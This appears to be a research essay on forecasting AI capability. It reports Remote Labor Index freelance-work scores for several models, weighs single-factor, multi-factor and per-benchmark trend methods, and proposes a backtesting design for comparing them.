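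The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's, and the score is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good. According to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent managed 2.5% when the index came out. In its November 2026 release of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic reported 41.3% for that model at high effort:

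| Model | Projects done at least as well as a professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | About 21% |
| GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra tied for first on the Epoch Capabilities Index in October and also tie on freelance work, as expected if a general factor drove both results. Anthropic's figures don't include GPT-6.2 Astra, so we can't tell from them whether its tie with Fable 5.2 on the index also holds for freelance work.

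The jump from about 21% to 41.3% also shows how much the apparent size of an advance depends on the task. In *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the new model was not appreciably better than Opus 5.5 for most purposes, but recommended it for difficult, complex or long tasks.

A forecaster in October 2025 could hardly have predicted 41% from the general trend, even with the right forecast for general capability. At the trend rate, capability would rise by about 0.6 units by November 2026. A benchmark starting at 2.5% would reach 8% if its slope were 2 and 41% if its slope were 5.5. When every model scores near zero, a forecaster can't tell from the data which slope is right. Better software for running the agents may also have contributed to the rise, and a trend in general capability would not capture that.

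### What would a fair test compare?

A general factor is worth using for forecasts only if it beats simpler methods. Three are worth comparing:

| Method | What it fits to past scores | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Separate trends | One curve over time for each benchmark | Too few scores to estimate each curve |
| One factor | One ability per model, with a single trend | Misses skills that grow at different rates |
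| Several factors | Two to four abilities, each with its own trend | Too many quantities to estimate from a sparse table |

The best method should depend on how much the benchmarks' true growth rates differ. Suppose scores on 20 benchmarks rise at the same rate, and a separate trend for each estimates its yearly gain with an error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, averaging the 20 estimates cuts the error to 5/√20, or 1.1 points. If the true rates instead vary around their average by 3 points, using the average for every benchmark gives a typical error of √(3² + 1.1²), or 3.2 points, which is still better than separate trends. If they vary by 8 points, the error is 8.1 points and separate trends are better. Several factors should help when the differences follow a pattern, for example when scores on all the coding benchmarks rise faster than the rest.

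The test should use only the scores available on a chosen date, such as 1 January 2025, to forecast the scores of models released over the following year. Researchers would have to choose the number of factors, the shape of the curves and the scale from the earlier data alone. They should repeat the test from several starting dates, because models released in the same year may all benefit from the same breakthrough. Hundreds of scores from that year could then amount to little more than one test of the trend.

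The two forecasting tasks need separate results. The first would be to predict most of a new model's scores from a few revealed ones, which would not count as successful predictions. The second would be to predict its scores using only information available before its release, such as the date, the developer and perhaps the planned amount of compute. A method could do well on the first task and badly on the second if progress suddenly sped up but the relations between benchmarks stayed the same.

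Researchers should judge every method by its errors on actual benchmark scores, because nobody can observe a future model's true position on a factor. They should also check the stated uncertainty, for example whether about 80% of later scores fall inside a method's 80% intervals. A useful minimum standard would be the forecast that next year's best score will equal this year's.

Factor models and separate trends for each benchmark need their own comparison on new benchmarks. A separate trend requires a history of scores, whereas a factor model can use the general trend once researchers have tested a few older models on the new benchmark. This may be the main practical advantage of factors, since developers replace benchmarks so often. But the older models must score well above zero, or the new benchmark's slope will be as hard to estimate as the Remote Labor Index's was at launch.

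The tests so far cover only parts of this design. Ruan and colleagues compared components with compute as predictors of later models' scores, but gave their method those models' other scores. The Rosetta Stone paper forecast a single factor from one past date and did not compare the forecast with separate trends for each benchmark. Forecasting practical work as well would also show whether extra factors help where the general index missed a gap between models, as it did with Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.
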